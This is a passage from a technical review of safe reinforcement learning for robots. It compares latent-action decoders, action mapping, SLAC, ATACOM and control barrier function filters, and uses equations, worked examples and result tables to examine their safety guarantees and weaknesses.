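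Penalties failed on the large map much as they did in the strategy game of Huang and Ontañón. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1, and each gave an average return of zero. The resulting policies each had about 140 violations. The method with a cost limit solved the task but had 773 violations in the runs used to tune it, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130.

Training the critic beforehand gives better results, but collecting the experience it needs could involve unsafe movements on a real robot. The critic also received only the agent's coordinates and whether it was school time, so it learned where danger lies on one map. A robot in a new building would need a critic that generalizes from the robot's observations, and these experiments did not test that.

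### SAFER's decoder and its safety variable

The options in LogiCity have known effects, whereas *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) uses learned codes. Its robot arm learns new tasks by trial and error, with a reward for success but no signal when it does something unsafe. The arm's only information about safety comes from earlier recordings in which every action is labeled safe or unsafe.

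The decoder computes the command as

$$a = f(z;\, s, c),$$

where $z$ is a code made of several continuous numbers, $s$ is the current camera image and $c$ is a safety variable. The decoder is a normalizing flow, a network that also works in reverse. For a given $s$ and $c$, every command has exactly one code, so the system can recover the code of any recorded command. It can also calculate how likely the decoder is to produce that command when codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution:

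$$p(a \mid s,c) = p_Z\big(f^{-1}(a;s,c)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(a;s,c)}{\partial a}\right|.$$

The first factor is the probability density of the code, which is highest at zero. The second accounts for how much the decoder stretches or squeezes the space around that code.

A separate network infers the safety variable $c$ from the last 16 images, which it summarizes in 8 numbers. Earlier images may show an object the robot must avoid that is hidden in the current image. The network outputs a distribution over $c$ during training, and the robot uses the mean of that distribution when it runs.

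Training is contrastive, which means that the decoder learns to make safe recorded actions likely and unsafe ones unlikely. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c)\big] - D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on unsafe actions and $D_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the distribution of $c$ close to a fixed one. The middle term can grow without limit as unsafe actions become less likely, so the researchers freeze it if training starts to diverge.

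Slack and colleagues derive this objective from a formal limit on the probability of unsafe actions. In the last step, they replace a density with its logarithm to make training more stable. The new objective can be arbitrarily larger than the original, so it is not the lower bound they claim, and a high score does not mean the formal limit holds.

### Is there a range of codes that is always safe?

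Once the decoder is trained, a high-level policy learns to choose $z$ for each new task. As a further protection, every number in $z$ must stay between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. This rule bans a fixed region of the code space, because $\eta$ is the same in every state. It can prevent all unsafe commands only if the decoder maps codes near zero to safe commands in every state.

Slack and colleagues say that some limit $\eta$ makes every allowed code safe in every state. They assume that a safe action always exists and that the decoder is ideal, meaning that every safe action is much more likely than every unsafe one. In their proof sketch, they argue that likely commands have codes near zero and unlikely ones have codes far from zero, so some limit must separate the two.

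A simple example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a robot has to steer around a post by choosing a single number from −1 to 1, and any value between −0.1 and 0.1 hits the post. The decoder gives this unsafe range 1% of the probability and splits the rest evenly between left and right, so each safe value is 11 times as likely as each unsafe one. However, a continuous, invertible decoder with a single number must keep the values in order, so codes near zero decode to the middle and codes on either side decode to left or right. All codes from about −0.0125 to 0.0125 hit the post. Every positive $\eta$ allows some of these codes, and reducing it makes a collision more likely.

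The mismatch comes from the second factor in the density formula. The decoder stretches a narrow band of codes over the whole width of the post, so each unsafe command is unlikely even though its code is near zero. Lowering the 1% narrows the band but doesn't remove it. If a code has several numbers, a decoder could put the unsafe commands farther from zero, but the assumptions don't require it to.

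The claim also needs a single positive limit, $\eta$, that works for all states. Even if each state had its own safe limit, those limits could shrink toward zero across an unlimited range of states, so no single $\eta$ would work. The assumption that a safe action always exists fails for a robot that is already moving too fast to stop.

The researchers estimate $\eta$ from the recordings. They convert recorded commands into codes and shrink the range until the share of unsafe actions inside it is low enough, which meant 15% or less in the main experiments. On one task, a tighter range reduced both violations and success because the robot could no longer explore enough to solve the task.

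They also drew random codes from ranges fitted to allow 0%, 15%, 30% and 45% unsafe actions, and report that the observed shares closely matched these limits. But a trained policy does not choose codes at random. If the unsafe codes in the range earn more reward, training will favor them, and the share of unsafe actions could exceed the limit.

### Violations on six grasping tasks

The tests were based on the board game Operation. A simulated arm had to lift an object out of a container, and each step in which it touched the container counted as a violation. Slack and colleagues recorded one million steps from a scripted controller with added noise across 40 tasks, and used six of the harder tasks for evaluation. The high-level policy trained for 50,000 steps on each of the six.

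The table compares SAFER with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns commands from scratch, and with PARROT, an earlier method with a similar decoder but no safety variable. The researchers trained PARROT only on safe actions from successful attempts.

| Task | Violations, SAC | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
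| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 12.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 25.7% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 33.9% | 54.4% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 6.3% | 83.3% |

SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on every task. On Tasks 3 and 4, the difference in violations between SAFER and PARROT was much smaller than the variation between runs, so SAFER's safety advantage there is uncertain. On Task 5, SAFER violated the rule in 3.4% of steps, which is well below 15% but too often for a robot working near people.

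PARROT committed 6,332 violations on Task 1, three times as many as SAC, although PARROT's training data contained no unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of generative models, which can assign high probability to data unlike anything in their training set. Without examples of unsafe actions, a decoder does not learn to give them low probability. PARROT's results got worse when its training data included unsafe actions from successful attempts without labeling them as unsafe. The labels therefore helped because they let SAFER treat unsafe actions differently from safe ones.

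Neither of SAFER's two additions, the safety variable and contrastive training, was enough alone. With contrastive training but no safety variable, success on Tasks 2 and 5 never exceeded 10%, and violations were high. With the safety variable but no contrastive training, the robot had more violations than PARROT on five of the six tasks, including 5,056 on Task 4. One possible reason is that, without contrastive training, nothing in the training process pushed the safety variable to represent danger.

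Another comparison casts doubt on how much of the safety came from the decoder. A method called Prior Explore used SAFER's decoder for 90% of its actions, without the trained policy choosing the codes, and SAC for the remaining 10%. It had more violations than SAC alone on every task, with 6,203 on Task 1. SAC's actions would account for only about 5,000 of these even if every one had been a violation. SAFER's better results must therefore come partly from the choice of codes, through the limit on $z$, the trained policy, or both. SAC almost never succeeded, and its own count may be low because the arm stayed away from the container and so could not touch it.

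A later method, *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), uses a separate predictor to judge safety instead of relying on the decoder. It learns skills from demonstrations and trains the predictor to estimate how risky each skill is in the current state. A planning step uses these estimates to pick safer skills while the robot explores, and the predictor keeps adapting to the new environment. The risk estimates change with the state, as a state-dependent mask would, whereas SAFER uses the same range for $z$ in every state.

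### Codes that stay close to recorded behavior

Two other methods keep the policy within a learned range of codes. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) does this to address a problem in offline reinforcement learning, not for safety. In offline reinforcement learning, software learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. The policy tends to drift toward actions that the recordings do not cover, and its estimates of future reward for those actions can be much too high.

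Their method, C-LAP, learns which codes are typical of the recordings in each state, as a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The policy outputs a number $\hat u$ between −1 and 1, and the system converts it into the code

$$u = \mu(s) + \hat u\,\tilde\epsilon\,\sigma(s).$$

If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1 and $\tilde\epsilon$ is 2, the policy can use only codes between 0 and 0.4. Unlike SAFER's range, this range changes with the state.

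On a benchmark with camera images, C-LAP achieved an average score of 58.8, compared with 31.5 for the best earlier method tested. Without the limit on codes, scores on a simulated walking task collapsed and the estimates of future reward became far too high. When the recordings came from an expert, even an untrained policy did well, because nearly every allowed code decoded to something the expert might have done. By the same logic, an untrained policy would drive recklessly if the recordings came from a reckless driver. Alles and colleagues measured reward but not safety, so their results show only that the limit keeps behavior close to the recordings.

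Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a similar idea to safety by changing what counts as typical. Their method, LSPC, trains a decoder on recordings that include the cost of each action, and weights each example by

$$w(s,a) = \exp\big(\lambda\,(V^c(s) - Q^c(s,a))\big).$$

Here $Q^c(s,a)$ is the expected future cost after action $a$, $V^c(s)$ is a reference cost for the state, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the decoder favors lower-cost actions. The main experiments used $\lambda = 2$.

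Suppose recordings show 90 cars passing a pedestrian fast and 10 passing slowly. A decoder trained without weights would make fast passing the typical behavior. If passing fast has an expected cost one unit higher, the weights make each slow example count 7.4 times as much, but slow passing still has 45% of the total weight. With a difference of two units, its share rises to 86%. The weights therefore work only as well as the cost estimates, and they can leave unsafe behavior in the typical range.

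Koirala and colleagues tested two policies that use the same decoder. LSPC-S picks random codes from a narrow range around zero. LSPC-O uses another network to pick, within a limited range, the codes that should earn the most reward. The table gives average results on 28 simulated tasks. The allowed limit is a cost of 1, so a policy with a lower cost may still have committed violations.

| Tasks | Imitating only safe recordings: reward / cost | LSPC-S: reward / cost | LSPC-O: reward / cost |
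|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (9) | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| Safety Gymnasium (11) | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| Tasks over the cost limit | 4 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Policies trained to imitate only safe recordings exceeded the cost limit on four tasks, which is further evidence that safe examples do not guarantee a safe policy. On a walking task, LSPC-S also exceeded the limit, with a cost of 1.28, while LSPC-O had a cost of 0.02. The "safe" range evidently contained both harmful and harmless codes, and LSPC-O, which chose codes for reward, happened to pick the harmless ones.

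But a range that looks safe when codes are drawn at random can be less safe under a policy trained to maximize reward. Koirala and colleagues warn that such a policy can exploit errors in the decoder and find codes within the allowed range that lead to unsafe or unfamiliar actions. When they lowered $\lambda$, LSPC-S stayed within its cost limit, but LSPC-O's costs rose, in some cases potentially to unsafe levels. The same concern applies to SAFER's 15% limit.

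In another test, the researchers swapped the two goals. The decoder learned high-reward behavior, and the other network then searched the range for low-cost codes. When the range was narrow, this network could not reduce costs effectively. A wider range lowered costs somewhat but also lowered rewards. If the data behind the typical range were not selected for safety, the range may contain few safe codes.

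The paper also proves a limit on how far the expected cost of LSPC-O can exceed the allowed cost $\kappa$:

$$V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,C_m\,\big(\sqrt{D_1} + \sqrt{D_2}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$C_m$ is the largest cost of a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ limit how much the safe policy differs from the learned policy and from the best possible one. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ both at 0.01, the proof's limit is about 2,800 times $C_m$. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 times $C_m$, so the proof gives useful protection only if the policies are almost identical.

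### No known tests with codes learned from video

No experiment has turned up in which researchers mask or penalize codes learned from unlabeled video and then count a robot's unsafe movements. One may exist, but the evidence so far comes from hand-defined skills and from codes learned with recorded commands. The closest work on video improves the codes. In *Segment to Focus*, codes trained only on the body's pixels were about as useful as those from a method that had action labels. The approach also worked when the outlines of the body were imperfect. Cleaner codes could make a ban easier to write, but the experiments did not forbid any code.

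The methods above would be hard to apply to video without changes. SAFER finds its limit by converting recorded commands into codes, but video contains no commands. A designer could find the limit after training the decoder on robot demonstrations, but SAFER used a million labeled steps, including unsafe ones. ViPRA's researchers recorded 180 demonstrations for each real single-arm task, and these probably include few unsafe steps because people who demonstrate a task usually try to avoid accidents. LSPC also needs a cost for every recorded action.

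Probabilistic option shielding may be easier to adapt, because training its critic does not require interpreting the codes. Researchers could treat each code as an option, run it in a simulator, check the resulting movements against written rules, and train the critic to predict how often the code finishes safely from each state. The robot would have to use codes at run time, as UniVLA does, and a critic trained in simulation might be inaccurate in real scenes. Such an experiment could also compare masking codes with checking the decoded commands.

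## Can the decoder be trained so that every code is safe?

SAFER trained its decoder to avoid unsafe commands but still had to limit the codes. If training could make the decoder follow the rule on commands for every code, this limit would not be needed.

In the wall example, let $D$ be the distance to the wall in centimeters, and let the code $z$ be any number from 0 to 1. A decoder that moves the gripper $z(D-1)$ cm toward the wall is safe for every code at every allowed distance. From 4 cm away, the codes cover all moves from 0 to 3 cm, and from 1 cm away, the gripper stays still for every code. Nobody could write such a short formula for a seven-joint arm among 20 obstacles, so researchers train a network instead.

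### Action mapping

Action mapping uses a decoder network to learn which commands are safe and a policy network to learn which of them is best for the task. Theile and colleagues developed the decoder first. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues then trained policies to use it (*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, 2024).

The safety rule enters through a feasibility model, a program that judges whether command $a$ is acceptable in state $s$. In its ideal form, it measures how badly the command could turn out:

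$$G(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[C(s,a,s') + \min_{\pi} C^{\tau}(s';\pi)\Big].$$

Here $C$ is the amount by which the step to the next state $s'$ exceeds the limits, and $C^{\tau}$ is the largest violation on any later step if the robot follows policy $\pi$ from $s'$. The maximum covers every next state the command might lead to, and the minimum means that the robot then behaves as safely as it can. The feasibility model $g(s,a)$ equals 1 if $G(s,a)=0$, and 0 otherwise. An exact model therefore rejects a command that does no harm now but makes a later accident unavoidable, as the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do.

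The decoder should not favor any particular safe command, because designers may want to reuse it for several tasks under the same rule. If the system draws codes uniformly at random, the decoded commands should follow the distribution

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{g(s,a)}{\int g(s,a')\,da'},$$

which is constant over the safe commands and zero elsewhere.

In each round of training, the system makes up a situation, such as a set of joint angles and obstacles, then draws 1,024 random codes and decodes them. It adds a little noise to each command so that the samples also include commands just beyond those the decoder currently produces. The feasibility model checks every sample. To estimate how densely the decoder covers each sample, the system places a small bell curve over each decoded command and adds the curves. The update moves commands toward safe samples with thin coverage and away from unsafe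 ones. This reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the decoder's distribution differs from $p$.

This stage needs no robot or reward, but it does need a great many checks of whether an action is safe. For the arm described below, training took a million steps with 16 situations each, and about 16 billion checks in total. Only a formula or a very fast simulator is fast enough for that many.

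The policy then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with codes as its actions. If the decoder is accurate, the policy never has to learn where the limits are.

### A seven-joint arm and a constant-speed path planner

Theile and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated arm modeled on a Franka robot. The arm had to bring its gripper to a target position and orientation among up to 20 spherical obstacles. Each command changed the seven joint angles, and no joint could exceed its limits or move faster than 0.3 meters per second. The simulated arm had no inertia and could always stop safely, so a feasibility model that looked one step ahead was exact.

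The researchers trained three policies with each method. Replacing every unsafe command with no movement prevented all violations, but the policy hardly learned anything at first, probably because the arm stood still most of the time. Projection and action mapping both learned much faster than the unprotected policy. Action mapping had fewer violations than projection and slightly better final performance, but some violations remained. Adding replacement after the decoder eliminated them and gave the best performance of all. The safety guarantee of this combination comes from checking the commands, and the check is less disruptive because the decoder rarely produces a command that needs replacing.

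Action mapping also took less computing time than projection. On a graphics processor, a decision with action mapping took about 1.5 milliseconds, while projection took 6.7 milliseconds even in its fastest configuration. Training took 16.8 hours for action mapping, including 5.5 for the decoder, and 23.5 hours for projection.

The second test used a vehicle that resembles a fixed-wing aircraft. It flies at constant speed, cannot turn too sharply and has to collect 10 targets among 30 rectangular obstacles. Each command consists of five numbers that describe a curve for the vehicle to follow. Because the vehicle cannot stop, there is no simple safe command to fall back on, and an exact feasibility model would have to look far ahead. The researchers used an approximate model that checks 64 points along the curve and looks about two decisions ahead.

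On this task, the unprotected policy ended every episode with a violation. A policy trained with an adjustable penalty had slightly fewer violations but did not learn to collect the targets. Projection did better, and action mapping did best. Projection moves unsafe proposals to the edge of the approved set, where an error in the feasibility model matters most, so it needed wider safety margins. Action mapping's decoder tends to stay away from the edge because its training smooths the distribution with bell curves. The smoothing also leaves some safe commands near the edge without a code, which makes the decoder somewhat too cautious.

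The quality of the feasibility model limits the quality of the decoder. When the model checked only four points along each curve, action mapping did only slightly better than the unprotected policy, presumably because an obstacle could fit between two points. Performance improved with more points and leveled off at about 32. Checking 128 points instead of four added little to the decoder's training time, because the computer can check them in parallel.

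### Why some codes remain unsafe

Theile and colleagues state that their decoder still produces some unsafe commands and gives no strict safety guarantee. More training would not remove all of these commands, because a continuous decoder cannot jump between separate regions of safe commands. Some codes therefore decode to the unsafe commands in between, as in the earlier example of the post.

In their first paper, Theile and colleagues trained a decoder to produce curved paths around obstacles. On a random map with paths to the left and right, 254 of 256 sampled paths were safe, and the other two probably lay on the transition between the left and right regions. The decoder produced more unsafe paths on a map with four small, widely separated regions.

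However, the narrow transition also helps learning. To switch sides of the post, a policy that outputs commands directly has to change its output by the post's whole width. In code space, the two regions almost touch, so a small change is enough. A policy whose codes follow a single bell curve can also try both sides, even though the decoded commands form two separate groups. Theile and colleagues observed this in the path planner, where the policy explored paths on both sides of an obstacle early in training and usually settled on one by the end.

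This exploration makes the policy choose codes near the transition more often. Suppose codes run from −1 to 1 and the robot hits the post when the code is between −0.01 and 0.01, which is 1% of the range. If the policy's codes follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 8% of its choices make the robot hit the post. Tests with random codes can therefore understate the risk, as with SAFER's limit.

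A finite codebook avoids this problem because the decoder does not have to produce commands for codes between entries. But each entry still has to decode to a safe command in every state, and the policy can reach only a limited number of safe commands.

### SLAC and learning on a real robot

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a decoder in a rough simulator and then used it on a real robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Each code has five parts with four options each, giving 1,024 possible codes. A code stays in use for 50 control steps, or about five seconds. During that time, the decoder keeps choosing new commands based on the robot's joint positions, its distance from the board or table, and similar measurements.

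The decoder learns without a task, from a reward for codes that have distinct effects. Each part of the code should control one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, without affecting the others. One classifier predicts each part of the code from its intended effect, and the decoder gets more reward when the prediction is correct. A second classifier predicts the same part from the other effects, and the decoder gets less reward when that prediction is correct.

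The safety rule is a set of penalties on commands and their consequences:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -0.01\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.1\,\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 - 0.2\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{collision}} - 0.05\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{force}}.$$

The first two terms discourage large commands and abrupt changes from the previous command, $a_{\text{prev}}$. The other two subtract a fixed amount whenever the robot collides with something or experiences excessive force.

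Unlike a feasibility model, these penalties do not rule anything out. The reward term for one part of the code is $\ln(1/4) \approx -1.39$ if the classifier guesses one of four options at random, and zero if it guesses correctly with certainty. Making a code recognizable can therefore increase the reward per step by about seven times as much as avoiding a collision. The researchers set some of the intended effects by hand, which changes these amounts, but the gain from a more distinctive code can still outweigh the penalty for a collision.

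The simulator only had to reproduce the rough geometry, such as a board the robot could touch, and each scene took less than 20 minutes to build. After 10 million simulated steps, the researchers froze the decoder and trained a new policy for each of four tasks on the real robot. They compared SLAC with SERL, which learns commands from scratch on the real robot, and RLPD, which also uses data from a simulated version of the task. Each method had 50 minutes of training on the real robot per task. The table gives the number of safety violations during this training, followed by the number of successes in 10 trials afterward.

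| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 1 / 9 | 8 / 0 | 34 / 4 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 4 / 8 | 22 / 0 | 37 / 2 |
| Push trash into a tray | 0 / 9 | 6 / 0 | 26 / 3 |
| Sweep trash into a bag | 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 | 33 / 0 |
| Total | 5 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 130 / 9 |

SLAC averaged one violation every 40 minutes, compared with about one every four and a half minutes for SERL. This is a large improvement for a robot learning by trial and error, but at that rate it would still have about 36 violations in a full day.

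The experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the safety penalties. Hu and colleagues tested SLAC without separate effects for the parts of the code, with a different learning algorithm and with much shorter codes. They also changed how the decoder estimates future reward. None of these tests removed the safety penalties, and for them the paper reports learning progress but not violations.

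Several other differences could have made SLAC safer. Its policy chose a code only about 600 times per task, while SERL chose a command at each of 30,000 steps, so SERL had far more chances to move erratically. The reward in real-world training also penalized collisions and large contact forces, so SLAC's policy could learn to avoid harmful codes. The missing comparison is to train a second decoder without $r_{\text{safe}}$, keep everything else the same and count the violations.

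SLAC also uses "masked" value functions, but unlike safety masks, these masks do not restrict which codes the policy can choose. The policy's reward has several terms, and a separate network predicts the future value of each. Each network's mask hides the parts of the code that do not affect its term, such as the camera direction when the term concerns the position of the base.

### ATACOM and safe action spaces from equations

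A designer who can write the safety rule as an equation may not need to train a decoder. In *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021) instead calculate a safe action space, using a method called ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold). The constraint manifold is the set of states that satisfy the safety equations, and the tangent space contains the directions in which the robot can move without leaving it.

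The wall example has only one constraint, $1-D \le 0$. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu$ that turns this inequality into an equation:

$$1 - D + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0.$$

The distance is therefore $D = 1 + \mu^2/2$, which can never be less than 1 cm. The policy outputs a number $\alpha$ that moves the system along this curve. Differentiating the equation gives the allowed direction of movement:

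$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot D\\ \dot\mu\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}\begin{pmatrix}\mu\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=-1$, the gripper approaches the wall at 0.94 cm per second when it is 5 cm away, 0.82 at 2 cm and 0.20 at 1.02 cm, and it stops at 1 cm. As with the generator mask, every output is safe because the motion that a given $\alpha$ produces depends on the state. With many joints and constraints, the computer uses linear algebra to find the allowed directions.

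A real robot cannot change velocity instantly, so the full method calculates accelerations and slows the robot before it reaches a limit. The controller also acts in short time steps, which lets the robot drift slightly off the curve, so ATACOM adds a correction to bring it back. In the simulated tests, violations stayed small but did not disappear, even with a perfect model of the robot's dynamics.

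The method requires constraints that are known and smooth enough to differentiate. It also requires either an accurate model of how motor commands move the robot or a controller that follows the calculated movements closely. In the original version, the constraints could depend only on the parts of the state that the robot controls directly, such as its joint angles. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* acknowledges that tracking errors could lead to dangerous violations, so its experiments exclude such errors.

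Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) represents obstacles with learned functions that return the distance to an object's surface, including in tasks where a robot interacts with people. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) proved that limited disturbances cause only limited violations if the command enters the equations of motion linearly. They also let a real robot continue learning while it played air hockey, whereas earlier ATACOM studies had used only finished policies on hardware.

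*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the map, but for a motion planner instead of a single command. It converts the policy's output into a goal that the planner can reach from the current state without breaking its constraints, and every feasible goal has exactly one corresponding output. Each plan must end in a set of states that the robot can stay within safely, which guarantees that a safe plan will also exist at later steps.

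This method requires the feasible goals to form a convex set. In tests on a simulated eight-joint table tennis robot, the planner handled local limits on the robot's movement, but the policy had to learn to avoid obstacles by itself. Action mapping can handle separate regions on either side of an obstacle, but it gives no guarantee. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the rule leaves a convex set of feasible goals.

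### Codes that already have a meaning

The decoders above define their own codes. A policy that learned from video starts with codes that already stand for visible changes, so its decoder has less freedom. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) measures whether the robot can carry out a code $z$ in state $s$:

$$\delta(s,z) = \inf_{s' \in \mathcal{R}(s)} \lVert I(s,s') - z\rVert_2.$$

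$\mathcal{R}(s)$ contains the states the robot can reach next, and $I$ is the inverse model, applied here to states instead of video frames. A value of zero means some reachable state matches the code exactly, or the robot can come arbitrarily close to a match. In the wall example, a code for moving 3 cm forward has no match when the robot is 2 cm from the wall. The paper also points out that a code between two achievable codes may be impossible to carry out.

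In such cases, a safe decoder has to output a different command, which changes the code's effect. Designers could estimate the size of this change by including in $\mathcal{R}(s)$ only the states that safe commands can reach. A large $\delta$ would then mean that the decoder could not be safe and also preserve the code's original effect. If the policy chose such codes often, it would have to learn their new effects.

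The decoder can sometimes be safe without changing the visible result. In one test, 95% of the sampled outcomes could be reached by at least two substantially different command sequences. For example, the same code could correspond to two routes to a cup, one passing close to a person's hand and the other avoiding it. A decoder trained with a feasibility model could learn to choose the safer route, but no experiment described here has tested this with codes from video.

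### When the rule, the robot or the scene changes

A decoder can adapt to a change only if the change appears in its inputs and resembles the training situations. The decoder for the seven-joint arm receives the obstacles' positions, so it can respond when one moves. The speed limit is not an input and influences the decoder only through the feasibility model during training, so the decoder cannot respond if the limit changes later.

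Suppose the designer lowers the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 meters per second. This changes one number in the feasibility model, but the decoder still produces commands for the old limit. If speed were the only constraint, the new set of safe commands would be two thirds as wide in each of the seven dimensions and have about 6% of the old set's volume, so about 94% of random codes would give commands that are too fast. Replacement would still prevent violations, but the arm would stand still in most of those cases.

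If the limit changed, the designer would have to retrain the decoder, and probably the policy as well, since many codes would then produce different movements. For the path planner, Theile and colleagues store codes rather than commands in the policy's training data, so after a change to the decoder, that data would describe the effects of the old one. A designer who expects the limit to change could make it an input to the decoder and vary it during training, so that one decoder could cover a range of limits.

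A decoder can fail more often on new objects even when the rule stays the same. In a simulated grasping test by Theile and colleagues, an action counted as feasible if the grasp succeeded. Between 88% and 99% of the decoder's grasps succeeded on the four types of object used in training, but only about 70% did on a box it had never encountered. A network that scored each possible grasp separately had an 86% success rate on the box. When the camera viewed the scene at an angle, that network's success rate on the box fell to 23%, even after training with that view, while the decoder's was 67%.

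SLAC's decoders still worked after some changes in the scene. The same decoder worked for both table tasks, and the whiteboard decoder worked with an obstacle that was missing from the simulator. However, the whiteboard decoder's inputs did not include the obstacle's position, so the policy had to learn to avoid the obstacle. This task also had SLAC's highest number of violations, but four violations in one task are too few to establish the cause.

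With ATACOM, a new rule or obstacle requires a new equation instead of new training. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) applied ATACOM to the output of π0, the general-purpose robot policy, on a real Franka arm. π0 had been trained on 300 demonstrations of the tasks but was not retrained for safety. Without ATACOM, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, the arm stayed safe in all trials and took an average of 25 seconds per successful attempt, compared with 23 without it. The success rate was similar overall but lower on the hardest task.

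Much of the remaining work was describing the scene. Tölle and colleagues used cameras and image segmentation to place a box around each obstacle, but drew the boxes by hand to make sure they were reliable. An obstacle without a box would not have affected the commands.

The table compares what each kind of change would require, based on how the three methods work.

| Change | Action mapping | SLAC | ATACOM |
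|---|---|---|---|
| A known obstacle moves | Nothing, if its position is an input | Nothing, if its position is an input | An updated position |
| A limit becomes stricter | A new feasibility model and decoder, and probably a new policy | New penalties, a new decoder and probably a new policy | A changed constraint |
| A different robot | A new feasibility model, decoder and policy | A new simulation, decoder and policy | A new model of the robot, and possibly a new policy |
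| A new kind of hazard | A new input and new training | A new simulated object, a new input and new training | A smooth constraint and a way to detect the hazard |

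## What can a check on motor commands guarantee, and what does it do to the policy above it?

Tölle and colleagues added ATACOM to π0 and made the arm safe without retraining the policy. Many of the filters researchers have put under such policies since 2025 use a different technique, the control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. The filter changes a command only if it would break that limit.

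### A barrier function for a wall

Take the wall example again, with the gripper $D$ cm from the wall and a limit of 1 cm. The command $u$ is the gripper's speed toward the wall in centimeters per second, so $\dot D = -u$. The safety function

$$h(D) = D - 1$$

is positive at safe distances, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Because $\dot h = -u$, the condition becomes a speed limit:

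$$u \le \alpha (D - 1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the limit is 8 cm per second at a distance of 5 cm, 2 cm per second at 2 cm, and 0 at 1 cm.

The filter then looks for the allowed command closest to the policy's proposal $u_p$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\,(u-u_p)^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ u \le \alpha(D-1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u^* = \min\big(u_p,\ \alpha(D-1)\big).$$

If the policy proposes an approach at 6 cm per second, the filter leaves the speed unchanged at a distance of 5 cm, reduces it to 2 cm per second at 2 cm, and reduces it to 0 at 1 cm. It always allows proposals to back away. The filter therefore projects each proposal onto a safe set, which it recomputes from the current distance.

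The condition on $\dot h$ implies that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If the gripper starts at 5 cm, where $h = 4$, the margin is still at least 0.54 cm after one second. The margin can approach zero but cannot become negative. A larger $\alpha$ lets the gripper keep its speed until it is closer to the wall.

*AegisFlow* (2026) gives the general definition. For a robot with dynamics $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, the function $h$ is a control barrier function if some available command in every state satisfies

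$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ can be any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition is linear in $u$, so finding the closest allowed command is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

### What the guarantee needs

The wall filter assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. Suppose that it can brake by at most 10 cm per second per second. At 6 cm per second it needs 1.8 cm to stop, so if it is only 2 cm from the wall, no command can keep it from breaking the 1-cm limit. A better dynamics model puts the braking distance into the safety function:

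$$h = D - 1 - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed toward the wall and $b$ is the maximum braking. At 6 cm per second, the gripper must now be at least 2.8 cm away. Under full braking $h$ stays constant, so as long as the gripper starts with $h \ge 0$, braking always satisfies the condition and a feasible correction always exists. With several obstacles and joint limits, the separate conditions can contradict each other and leave no feasible command.

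The filter also needs correct perception. If it overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.6 cm, it stops the gripper 0.4 cm from the wall. If the obstacle is instead the earlier cart, rolling closer at 1 cm per second, and the filter treats it as stationary, the gripper ends up 0.5 cm from the cart when the policy keeps pushing forward. Subtracting the cart's speed from the limit on $u$ fixes this if the robot can measure that speed.

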